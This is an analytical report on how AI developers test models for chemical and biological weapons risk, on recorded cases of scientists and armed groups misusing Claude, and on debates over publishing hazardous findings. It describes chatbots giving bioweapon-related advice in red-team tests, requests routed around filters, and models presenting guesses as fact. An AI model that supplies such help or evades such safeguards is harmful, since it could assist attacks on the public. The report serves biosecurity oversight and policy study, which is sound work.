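Google DeepMind judges models against "critical capability levels". In the September 2025 version of its framework, a model reaches the CBRN level if it could help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. This test is broader than Anthropic's because it includes nuclear and radiological weapons, and harder to apply because someone has to estimate the harm. Google also sets an earlier alert threshold to warn it before a model reaches the critical level. In August 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached this threshold.

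### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

The quickest tests are sets of questions. The best known in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Zhang and colleagues used in their trial with novices. SecureBio developed it with the Center for AI Safety and says it has 322 questions on practical laboratory virology, including why an experiment might have failed. Some questions include images. The test mainly covers methods with dual-use potential but leaves out openly hazardous material.

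To get a question right, a model has to select every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones. With five statements, a random guess would succeed once in 2⁵ = 32 tries, or about 3% of the time. The experts' average of 22.1% on questions in their own specialties is therefore better than it looks.

Models passed that average quickly. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that Claude had gone from scoring below the experts to comfortably above them within a year. In April 2026, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than any expert who had taken the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to do so. That September, Anthropic reported a score of 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1, more than two and a half times the expert average.

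A low score on such a test is more informative than a high one. A model that can't identify why an experiment failed probably can't guide a beginner through it, so a low score is an easy way to rule out danger. A high score shows that the model has useful knowledge, but it doesn't show whether a beginner could get that knowledge from the model and use it. Once every leading model scores above the experts, the test can no longer rule out danger for any of them.

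It also stops being a good way to compare models. Anthropic recently updated the software that runs the test. The new version gave Claude Mythos 5 a score of 59% and Claude Opus 5 a score of 55%, while the old version had put Opus 5 ahead, by 59% to 56%. Anthropic doesn't consider such differences meaningful. A rough calculation supports this. If one treats the 322 questions as a random sample of possible virology questions, the standard error of a score of 58% is:

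$$\sqrt{\frac{0.58\times 0.42}{322}}\approx 2.8\ \text{percentage points}$$

Refusals can distort the scores too. On a SecureBio test about especially worrying pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions. Developers therefore run many of these tests, like the uplift trials, on a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Even the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally declined to help.

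### Longer tests and expert judgement

As question sets lose their value, developers have turned to longer tasks. Anthropic uses two on planning a complex virology project and treats any score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. In the document reporting its tests, Anthropic concluded that the model's abilities "may cross the CB-1 threshold", but the executive summary states more firmly that the model "has CB-1 capabilities".

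For CB-2, Anthropic worked with the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics on a test of RNA sequence design. The model receives measurements of some sequences, predicts the measurements of others and designs new sequences that should do well. Dyno had already given this task to 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. Mythos 5.1 scored above the 75th percentile of this group, and one of its eight attempts scored higher than all 57 people on prediction. In a related test on a harmless virus used in gene therapy, Mythos 5.1 did better using its own reasoning than a specialised protein model did.

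By these numbers, Mythos 5.1 already matches leading specialists on parts of the work. Anthropic still judged it below CB-2, mostly because of what experts saw when they tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with its help. They rated its contribution from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (insights that only a few people in the world could offer). The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it on a par with a knowledgeable specialist, a third gave it 0, and none of the experts gave it 4.

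The experts found that the model rarely had new ideas, accepted a weak plan instead of challenging it, and presented guesses as established figures. Anthropic argues that these faults matter more than high scores, because someone who lacks the relevant expertise would not notice them. The company calls its automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" for a decision.

This reasoning is sensible, but Anthropic acknowledges a weakness in it. The experts mainly used the helpful-only version, and the company suspects that its faults are somewhat worse than the finished model's. The evidence for placing Mythos 5.1 below the threshold may therefore understate its abilities.

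*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the published evidence, also stresses that the decision depends heavily on these expert exercises. It notes that Anthropic's newest automated test for CB-2, the RNA task, dates from May 2026. Three months later, the company reported that its model performed as well as the best people on the task.

OpenAI has been trying other kinds of test. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one based on 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics, in which the model estimates how likely each experiment was to support its hypothesis. The model can't have read the answers, so the test measures something closer to scientific judgement than to recall. Another test grades the novelty of a model's methods separately from their accuracy, and a third measures how much of a simulated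 laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone, using benign organisms. OpenAI calls the first two exploratory, and 21 results are too few to distinguish between models of similar ability.

### Protection without proof of danger

In 2025 two companies added protections to their models even though tests had not shown that the models were dangerous.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections, which it called AI Safety Level 3. The company said it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model could help people with basic scientific training develop CBRN weapons, though it had not established that the model could do so. In July, OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI treated it as having High capability in biology while stating that it had no definitive evidence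 that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Both decisions moved the burden of proof. A developer that waits for proof of danger will sometimes release a dangerous model unprotected, while one that demands proof of safety will sometimes restrict a harmless one. If $p$ is the probability that the model is dangerous, $L$ the expected loss from leaving a dangerous model unprotected, and $C$ the cost of unnecessary protections, then protecting it is worthwhile when

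$$pL>C,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the loss without protections would be a thousand times greater than the harm the protections do. They would then be justified at any probability of that loss above 0.1%, which is far short of proof. The protections do some harm, because Anthropic's stricter safeguards also limit legitimate research in biology. But that harm is small compared with an epidemic, and the developer can remove the protections later.

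Anthropic's CB-1 classifications are still partly precautionary. The company says it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having CB-1 capabilities and that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes. Short summaries can omit this qualification, as Anthropic's own summary for Mythos 5.1 did.

Anthropic has been less consistent about CB-2. It concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. Under the standard it used in May 2025, uncertainty would have been enough for the higher classification. It compromised by keeping the lower classification but adding some of the extra restrictions.

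### Current judgements

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. The company found it only modestly different from Mythos 5.1 and gave it the same expanded biological safeguards as the public version of that model. Anthropic also treats the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, so the classification no longer distinguishes its strongest model from its mid-range one.

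In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2. It sells the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5.2, with strong biology safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In an exercise quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), teams used the model to write research reports in 16 hours. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without it; the equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. However, no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model misjudged which ideas were new. Anthropic's decision looks reasonable, because producing infeasible plans faster does little to replace a leading specialist.

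OpenAI rates both of its November models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as High for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). SecureBio tested Astra before its release and reported mixed changes from earlier models, with no clear jump in biology (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

### Who checks the developers

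A developer sets its own thresholds, chooses the tests and decides whether its product has passed. It also loses money if a launch is late. Defenders of this arrangement usually reply that outsiders take part. According to the Future of Life Institute, the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans in Anthropic's 2025 trial. Specialist organisations also test many models before release.

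How much an outside evaluation helps depends on its terms. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. It drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before both published it. METR looked at how much the model might speed up AI research, not at weapons, and said its work wasn't meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Such an evaluation can uncover a problem, but it falls far short of an audit.

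SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra is a better example of outside testing making a difference. SecureBio received access on 26 October and sent preliminary findings four days later, including that an early version, running without OpenAI's separate filters, rarely refused the requests in one of its tests. OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch, which would have left little time to fix a more serious problem.

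Outsiders also depend on what a company publishes. Google gave only a brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro and withheld many of the results, as Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 4.5*. He found Anthropic's 150 pages much better, though they shared the same fault to some degree. A company can also make a good decision and fail to carry it out. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological filters did not run on traffic from its contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The public learned of this from Anthropic, which counts in the company's favour, but nobody outside had been in a position to notice it during those eleven months.

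### Vague thresholds and sudden jumps

Words such as "significantly help" can be interpreted in many ways. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 belonged below CB-2, but he wanted to know what higher score would have changed that conclusion. Anthropic has no such number. It would presumably reply that models soon exceed any fixed score without becoming able to replace an expert, as happened with the virology test. That is a fair reason not to rely on one number, but a company that weighs all the evidence afterwards can also find reasons for the conclusion it prefers.

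Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) described the CB-2 threat as moderately resourced groups, including teams with expert support, making novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet give "uplift to already well-resourced actors" in that work. By late May, Anthropic had rewritten the threshold so that a model meets it only if it can substitute for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic called the change a clarification, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies.

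In June, Anthropic's system card for *Claude Fable 5* and Mythos 5 said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but still placed it below CB-2. The company called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Under the February reasoning, Mythos 5 would have been harder to place below CB-2. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that the new version covers only the replacement of scarce expertise and ignores other ways a model could help. In Anthropic's defence, experts can judge more easily whether a model does a particular person's job than whether it gives "uplift", and the company expanded its safeguards for Mythos 5 anyway.

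Mowshowitz also worries that the tests may miss a sudden jump. Each new model scores a little higher than the last, and each time the company decides that the increase isn't enough to make the model dangerous. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' remaining faults, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

This concern is reasonable because the case that the model falls short of CB-2 depends on a few specific faults, such as poor judgement about which ideas are new. If a developer fixed those faults, or a user found a way to work around them, abilities that already match those of specialists would suddenly become much more useful. Anthropic says that better prompting and tools already reduce some of the faults, although the model still lacks new ideas. The extra safeguards partly address the concern because they apply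 before the model crosses the threshold, but they would not help if the jump in ability were large enough to defeat them.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes a more systematic version of the same idea. Developers would commit in advance to a series of warning levels below each threshold, each triggered by partial evidence. Outsiders could then see why a company had added protections to a model it officially considered below the threshold, and the company would have less freedom to reinterpret the results afterwards. Google's alert threshold is a simple example.

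### How far the tests are from real harm

Several steps separate even a perfect test score from a weapon, as Peppin and colleagues objected in 2024. Developers now accept much of this criticism. Anthropic plans to drop a SecureBio test in which models design DNA fragments, because it doubts that a good score is strong evidence that the designs would work in a living system.

Tests can understate danger as well as exaggerate it. Anthropic warns that short tests may miss the effect of general improvements that make all biological research more productive. For example, a test made up of separate tasks would not measure a model's ability to keep a long project organised. The tests are much better at detecting a change than at estimating how many more attacks would succeed.

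### Thresholds based on risk

Raman and colleagues, writing for the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, call capability an imperfect proxy for risk. Other researchers have argued for defining thresholds by the likelihood and impact of harm, as regulators do in some other industries. For example, a government might limit how much any AI system may raise the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic.

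Such a rule would address the risk people care about, but nobody can yet measure that risk well enough. Righetti's estimate of the yearly chance of such an epidemic with a more capable AI ranges from well below 1% to well above it. If the limit were 1%, a developer and its critics could read the same estimate and disagree about whether the model had crossed it. Raman and colleagues recognise that estimates for rare events often give a very broad range instead of a clear line.

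They suggest keeping capability tests but setting "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety, low enough to allow for errors in the estimates and for protections that fail. They also want developers to model how severe each outcome would be and to consider how a model's abilities might combine. The precautionary decisions of 2025 came a few months later and fit this advice, though each company chose its own margin.

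Raman and colleagues also recommend judging an increase in risk against an appropriate base case, and the choice of base case can determine whether a model is judged dangerous. Anthropic's February report distinguishes between the risk its models add when other companies' models are already available and the risk if every developer had models and practices like its own. If five companies sold equally capable models, withdrawing any one of them would change the risk little, even if the five together had made attacks much more likely. None of the companies would then exceed a threshold based only on added risk.

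Companies are badly placed to solve this problem on their own. Raman and colleagues want governments, independent experts and the public to help set the thresholds. At the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the European Union announced that they intended to define their own thresholds.

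## What does recorded misuse show?

Researchers use trials and tests to estimate what people could do with a model. Records of what people have actually done are much scarcer, because usually only the developer can see conversations with a chatbot. The fullest public record is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026), which covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Much of it deals with hacking, fraud, surveillance and propaganda, but one part presents five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support developing biological weapons. Anthropic believes that no private company had published this kind of evidence before.

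The five cases show how trained scientists, several of them with links to a state, use a model in research that has more than one possible purpose. None of the cases involves a novice, a terrorist or anyone who said they wanted to hurt people, so they reveal little about the lone attacker in the barrier-lowering argument.

### Five cases from biology

Three of the cases concern viruses and two concern toxins. Anthropic's automatic filter, which blocks dangerous biological requests, affected the cases very differently.

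| Research | Claude's help | Effect of the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Editing of research write-ups | Blocked an earlier grant application |
| Bird flu in mammals | Study design, data analysis, writing | Confined the work to the weakest models |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | A complete grant application | None |
| Venom toxins | A catalogue of toxins and software to design new ones | Very little |
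| Toxins and related proteins | Redesign by computer, progress reports | Very little |

Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne virus that can cause months of pain. The grant application proposed research that could have made the virus more harmful. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute, which added to Anthropic's suspicion. Anthropic infers from the later write-ups that the research went beyond a proposal.

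The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about an early-stage project. Anthropic describes the help as mainly clerical. The models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, could not do expert-level biology, and the filter kept the researcher from using better ones.

In the orthopoxvirus case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistics. The filter didn't block the request because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Claude gave more substantial help here than in the other four cases, but a scientist at a specialised laboratory could presumably have written the application without it, so the benefit was probably the time saved.

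Both toxin projects had largely medical aims, such as finding new painkillers. Many toxins have medical uses. Doctors now treat migraine with tiny amounts of botulinum toxin, which several countries pursued as a weapon. Anthropic had designed its filter to keep novices away from known weapons capable of catastrophe, so research on new compounds mostly passed through it. In one project, the scientist told Claude to describe the substances vaguely in progress reports for a national research programme.

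Anthropic banned the accounts it found and used the cases to improve its safeguards. In the chikungunya case it also alerted other AI developers and government authorities, but the operator of the service the researchers used regained access within days. The company withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries. "We do not assert that they intended harm," Anthropic writes, adding that identifying them could put them in danger.

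Anthropic says it closed the accounts in both toxin cases because the scientists were using Claude from places where the company doesn't offer it, so the bans didn't require a judgement about intent.

### Why a request rarely reveals its purpose

Someone making a vaccine and someone making a weapon may both need to know how a virus escapes the immune system. They can ask a model the same question in the same words, and a correct answer helps both. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that nobody announces a plan to kill everyone "in a comic book kind of way". Anthropic treats open malice as a sign that someone is not very sophisticated, since a careful person would hide it.

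A chatbot user who honestly describes their research may still be wrong about its purpose. Anthropic compares the problem to Biopreparat, the Soviet organisation that secretly developed biological weapons. Most of its thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Ken Alibek, its first deputy director, who defected to the United States in 1992, described colleagues who learned the real purpose only after a promotion.

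The comparison shows that a weapons programme could look like ordinary research to the researchers working on it. It provides no evidence that any of these five projects belonged to one. If used carelessly, it would also leave researchers unable to clear themselves of suspicion, because their sincere talk of vaccines would fit a weapons programme as well as a vaccine programme.

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh a suspicious sign. The odds that a project belongs to a weapons programme change according to how much more common the sign is in such programmes than in civilian science:

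$$\frac{P(W\mid E)}{P(C\mid E)}=\frac{P(W)}{P(C)}\times\frac{P(E\mid W)}{P(E\mid C)}$$

Here $W$ means that the project belongs to a weapons programme, $C$ means that it is civilian, and $E$ is the sign. One such sign is that a scientist disguised their location. In a country where Anthropic blocks its service, everyone who uses Claude has got around the block, whatever they are working on. Both probabilities in the last fraction are then close to 1, so the sign barely changes the odds.

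A request for vague descriptions of a toxin is a more informative sign of weapons work, though researchers also keep unpublished work confidential. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 200 such projects belongs to a weapons programme, and that these requests are five times as common in those projects as in the others. Such a request would then raise the chance that a project belongs to a weapons programme from 0.5% to about 2.5%. That may justify refusing help as a precaution, but it would be a very poor basis for accusing anyone.

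### Did Anthropic find a weapons programme?

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, thinks the cases can't support that conclusion. He told Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*) that it was impossible to determine "what, if any, relationship this research had" to a state weapons programme. Scientists have good reasons to study the viruses, which already circulate in parts of the world and threaten public health there. The US military also pays for research on diseases that might infect its troops, so a military institute's involvement isn't proof of a weapons programme. Koblentz would want to see the scientists' publications, the institute's funding and other evidence that the country has an active programme.

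Koblentz says secrecy can be a sign of weapons work but can also mean that scientists want the best tools for their careers. Another specialist, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, thought the people in these cases could be legitimate researchers seeking the help that their American and European colleagues already have.

Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence, read Anthropic's findings before publication and took the opposite view. Volz reports that he called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. That goes well beyond what Anthropic published. Weber also said that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop biological weapons. If so, a project in one of those countries is more likely to be part of a weapons programme than a similar project elsewhere. But Anthropic didn't name the countries in its five cases, so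 readers can't apply that argument to them. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also read the findings in advance. She thought they gave real-world support to the fear that bad actors were covertly using advanced AI to create pathogens.

Anthropic's position is closer to Koblentz's than to Weber's. Common Dreams, quoting NBC News, reports that the company found no concrete instance of a scientist seeking to use Claude for nefarious purposes. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the cases are evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats" but of significant dual-use research associated with "state actors of concern".

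In the same document, Anthropic reports a figure that helps put the five cases in proportion. It reviewed 30 days of activity that it associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 distinct research efforts. It describes most of them as ordinary civilian science and says that some had notable dual-use potential. McPhillips's CNN story, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, blurred this distinction by presenting all 35 as efforts with "potentially concerning activity". Anthropic didn't say how many had notable dual-use potential, so nobody outside the company can calculate a rate.

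Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching and disclosing the attempts. "The bad news is that those efforts were voluntary," he added, in a statement that Gounder quotes. He pointed out that no US policy required anyone to assess leading models for biological risks of this size. His criticism applies even if the five cases were harmless, because a private company would then have cut off legitimate scientists on its own judgement. If the cases were a real threat, the public learned of it only because that company chose to publish.

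### Missiles, drones and other conventional weapons

The users' purpose was much easier to recognise in the same document's six cases on conventional weapons. Three of these were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four cases people used Claude to help develop weapons or military software, and in the other two they used it to buy equipment or gather intelligence.

The Yemeni group was working on guided rockets and missiles. Volz writes that the context points to the Houthis, the militia backed by Iran. According to Anthropic, the group used Claude in place of human software engineers, and Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon.

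In one of the Russian cases, a small team, probably freelancers, used Claude to write software for a swarm of armed drones that could choose targets, including people, and attack them without human approval. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. A working version would meet Kallenborn's criteria for a weapon of mass destruction. The team claimed to have state funding, but Anthropic couldn't verify this.

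This weakens one reason to think only governments could build such swarms. Writing the software used to require a sizeable engineering staff, but here a few people with an AI model made at least some progress. They would still have to obtain the drones and get them past defences, and a simulation doesn't show that the software would work in battle.

The people in the four development cases already had relevant expertise and access to hardware. Claude did skilled work for them, which broadly fits the 2018 prediction by Brundage and colleagues that AI would make familiar attacks cheaper. These cases are better evidence for that prediction than for the claim that AI enables beginners to make weapons.

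The second Russian case again shows how hard it is to judge intent. A procurement manager used Claude to find suppliers and draft requests for goods with both civilian and military uses. Each request looked like routine office work, but together they showed a probable effort to supply Russian defence customers despite European trade controls. Anthropic could see this pattern because it had many of the manager's conversations, but a filter that checks one message at a time could not have detected it.

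### The transcripts of April 2026

Five months earlier, The New York Times had published *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). Scientists shared with the newspaper more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots discussed how to acquire, make or spread biological agents. Many of these scientists test models for AI companies. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that one chatbot had answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask". Its maker added some protections after his tests, but he considered them insufficient.

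The New York Times showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the suggestions for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could make a virus and compared the task to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together. He worried more about experienced people using AI. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, also thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine an attack.

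Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all said that the conversations lacked the detail needed to cause harm. Google added that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said there was "an enormous difference" between plausible text and what someone would need to act.

GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, tried something similar with a chatbot and reached a conclusion between the two. The chatbot's answers broadly matched published research and gave no complete protocol, but they were accurate enough to help a trained person with a suitable laboratory.

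The transcripts record tests rather than misuse, since the people asking were trying to expose weaknesses. They are good evidence that the safeguards on some public models failed. It is hard to estimate from them how often this happens, because the scientists chose which conversations to share and nobody counted the refusals. They also don't show that the advice would have worked. One scientist received 8,000 words of instructions from a Google model and judged them partly inaccurate but still potentially of significant help to someone with malicious intent. A beginner might not have noticed the errors.

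The New York Times also describes one case involving an alleged attacker. Police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a 35-year-old physician whom they accused of trying to produce the poison ricin for an attack on behalf of the Islamic State group. A lead investigator said the man had asked ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search for advice. OpenAI replied that, based on public reports, he had looked for information already available online.

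If the accusation is true, a trained man with a respected career was willing to attempt a poisoning, contrary to the pattern Amodei expects. But this is a single case, and it provides little evidence about epidemics because ricin is a toxin and doesn't spread from person to person. It is also unclear from the public account whether the AI tools gave him any information that an ordinary search would not have.

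### Missing cases and missing comparisons

Anthropic says its five cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it had found. The Associated Press story carried by WDBO repeats this caveat. The cases can prove that certain kinds of misuse happen, but not how common they are. Comparing them with next year's cases won't reveal a trend if the company searches harder or changes how it chooses cases.

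Anthropic also can't publish misuse it didn't detect. The people best at hiding their purpose are the least likely to appear in its records, so the known cases probably overrepresent careless users. Its filters have had gaps too, including the eleven months when they didn't run on contractors' traffic.

Misuse of other companies' models is a larger gap in Anthropic's records. In the chikungunya case, when Claude refused a biology request, the platform could send it to a competitor's more permissive model. Gounder points out that Anthropic didn't say which model that was or whether it answered. Misuse of open-weight models is even harder to detect, because anyone can run them on their own computer, where the developer never sees the conversation. A fall in the misuse Anthropic records could therefore mean that fewer people were attempting it, or that they had switched to other models.

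The records also don't show what would have happened without AI. An uplift trial has a control group, but nobody can observe the same bird flu researcher working for the same weeks without Claude. The estimate that Claude's help was limited comes from Anthropic, the company that supplied it. The estimate is plausible given how weak the two models were, but outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic proposes reserving the most capable biology tools for vetted users because intent is hard to read, and that reasoning would hold even if Claude had made no difference in any of the five cases.

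It is tempting to take comfort from the fact that no one has caused an epidemic with AI's help. The New York Times counts only a few dozen biological attacks since 1970, all fairly small. But rare events provide little evidence over a short period. Righetti's central estimates for a deliberate epidemic, 0.15% a year without more capable AI and about 1% with it, give these chances of seeing none in four years:

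$$(1-0.0015)^4\approx 99.4\%,\qquad (1-0.01)^4\approx 96.1\%$$

Even if AI had already multiplied the risk of an attack by nearly seven, four years without one would be almost as likely as if the risk had not risen, so the public record of attacks would probably look the same as it does now.

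## Should researchers publish findings that could help make weapons?

Much of the public evidence about AI and weapons is missing details that someone judged would help an attacker more than an honest reader. Anthropic left out the names of the scientists in its five biology cases, Urbina's team withheld its list of toxic molecules, and the organisers of uplift trials withhold the attack plans that volunteers wrote. Physicists and biologists have made such judgements for decades and still disagree about how to make them.

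### Data, ideas and attention

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, defined an information hazard in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorted these hazards partly by the form in which the information spreads.

A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal germ or the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which can be dangerous even without such details. A well-prepared physicist might need only the idea that fission could power a bomb to work out the rest. Even the news that somebody has succeeded helps a rival, who then knows that the effort won't be wasted.

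Bostrom's third category, the attention hazard, covers information that is already public. An attacker has to search through many possible ways to do harm to find an effective one. An expert who points out the most promising ones shortens that search, even without revealing any new facts. This weakens the argument that findings can be published because the information is already on the internet.

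These distinctions affect what an editor can achieve by cutting a paper. Removing the methods deals with the data hazard, but the shortened paper still reports that the experiment worked, and the cut itself may attract attention. Bostrom's paper catalogues these harms, and he says explicitly that he isn't trying to weigh them against the benefits of information, so it can help an author notice a danger but not decide whether to publish.

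### What openness is for

One reason to publish is that other people can find the mistakes. For example, other researchers were able to recount the DNA task in the trial by Hong and colleagues only because they could check the participants' notebooks.

Scientists also publish for credit. Jobs, grants and prizes depend on being the first to publish a finding, so researchers have a strong motive to evade a rule that would make them lose priority. Defenders also need information, since a company can't repair a weakness it doesn't know about. The public has more reason to accept expensive precautions if it can see the evidence for them.

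The purposes of publishing don't all require the same parts of a paper. Establishing credit takes only a dated record. The public mostly needs the result and an honest account of how the researchers reached it, while someone repeating the experiment needs the details. This makes partial publication possible, though people trying to check the results lose the most from it.

### Fission, recombinant DNA and bird flu

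Early in 1939, physicists learned that uranium nuclei could split. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that a chain reaction might make a bomb possible, and he asked colleagues in several countries not to publish their measurements of the neutrons released. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published theirs anyway in March and April. The American groups then saw little point in holding back and published too.

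Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe another physicist who tried to keep his discovery secret. Joseph Rotblat, in Poland, noticed the extra neutrons independently and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he came to fear a German bomb more than a leak and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and his co-authors say that his disclosure triggered Britain's bomb project, although historians more often credit a 1940 memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls.

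Efforts to withhold uranium research worked better from 1940, when Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organised a committee to which American journals sent uranium papers before printing them. The journals recorded when each paper had arrived and printed many of them after the war with the original dates, so authors kept credit for being first. The voluntary scheme worked because there were few journals to persuade, most authors feared the same enemy, and nobody had to give up credit. Those conditions were missing in 1939, when one dissenting laboratory was enough to end an earlier attempt.

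The biologists who met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 were worried about accidents. New techniques let them move genes between species, and some feared that a modified microbe would escape and cause disease. In mid-1974 a group of American scientists had called for a moratorium on some of these experiments until researchers could discuss the risks. Researchers observed the moratorium, and the participants at Asilomar then agreed on guidelines that allowed most of the work to resume, with stricter containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous.

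Asilomar showed that scientists could pause their research, discuss it and resume under rules they set themselves. People often cite it as a model for AI, but it settled much less about publication than its reputation suggests. It dealt with how to do the experiments safely, and the organisers deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda. Containment can stop a microbe from escaping a laboratory, but it doesn't limit what people can learn from a published paper.

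The bird flu dispute of 2011 and 2012 was about whether to publish experiments that were already finished. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had made H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals print the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. In March 2012, after reading revised manuscripts, the board voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full.

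The board changed its mind because the revised papers made the viruses look less dangerous than the first reports had, and because the details were expected to help laboratories watch for similar changes in nature. Nobody had a workable way to give the missing details to the flu researchers who needed them while keeping them from everyone else, so the choice was between publishing everything and withholding it from people with a good claim to see it. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) adds that the reversal left it uncertain whether anyone would have obeyed the original recommendation. Meanwhile, the Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he could send his paper to an American journal, so his research was dual-use in the export-control sense too.

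The dispute persuaded many people that review should begin before an experiment, when a committee can still change the design. Once the results exist, several people know them, and refusing to publish can only slow their spread. The dispute didn't produce an agreed rule about redaction.

### Attackers and defenders

Arguments for publishing dangerous findings often come from computer security, where people usually announce a flaw after the vendor has had time to fix it. AI researchers borrowed this practice, along with phrases such as "responsible disclosure", in the 2019 debate over whether OpenAI should release GPT-2 in full. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined whether they were right to borrow it.

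Shevlane and Dafoe's model compares how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. How much it helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or getting it from one another, and on whether they can use it. Some papers contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without years of training and a large budget. Publication therefore makes the most difference to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are able enough to apply a finding but not to have made it themselves.

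Defenders also have to understand the finding and may have known it already. But they face two further obstacles. An effective defence has to exist, and somebody has to get it to everyone who needs it. Shevlane and Dafoe's examples differ mostly on these two points:

| Knowledge | What defenders can do with it |
|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | Write a patch, often within weeks, and send it out over the internet |
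| A flaw in master-key locks | Replace the locks or give up master keys, building by building |
| How to make a new virus | Develop a vaccine or treatment, if one is feasible in time |
| How to enrich uranium | Very little, since a centrifuge design doesn't improve a bomb shelter |

A small calculation shows how much the spread of a fix matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that publishing a weakness doubles the number of successful attacks, and that a fix stops 90% of them wherever people have installed it. If the fix reaches a share $c$ of the targets, publication reduces the total only when

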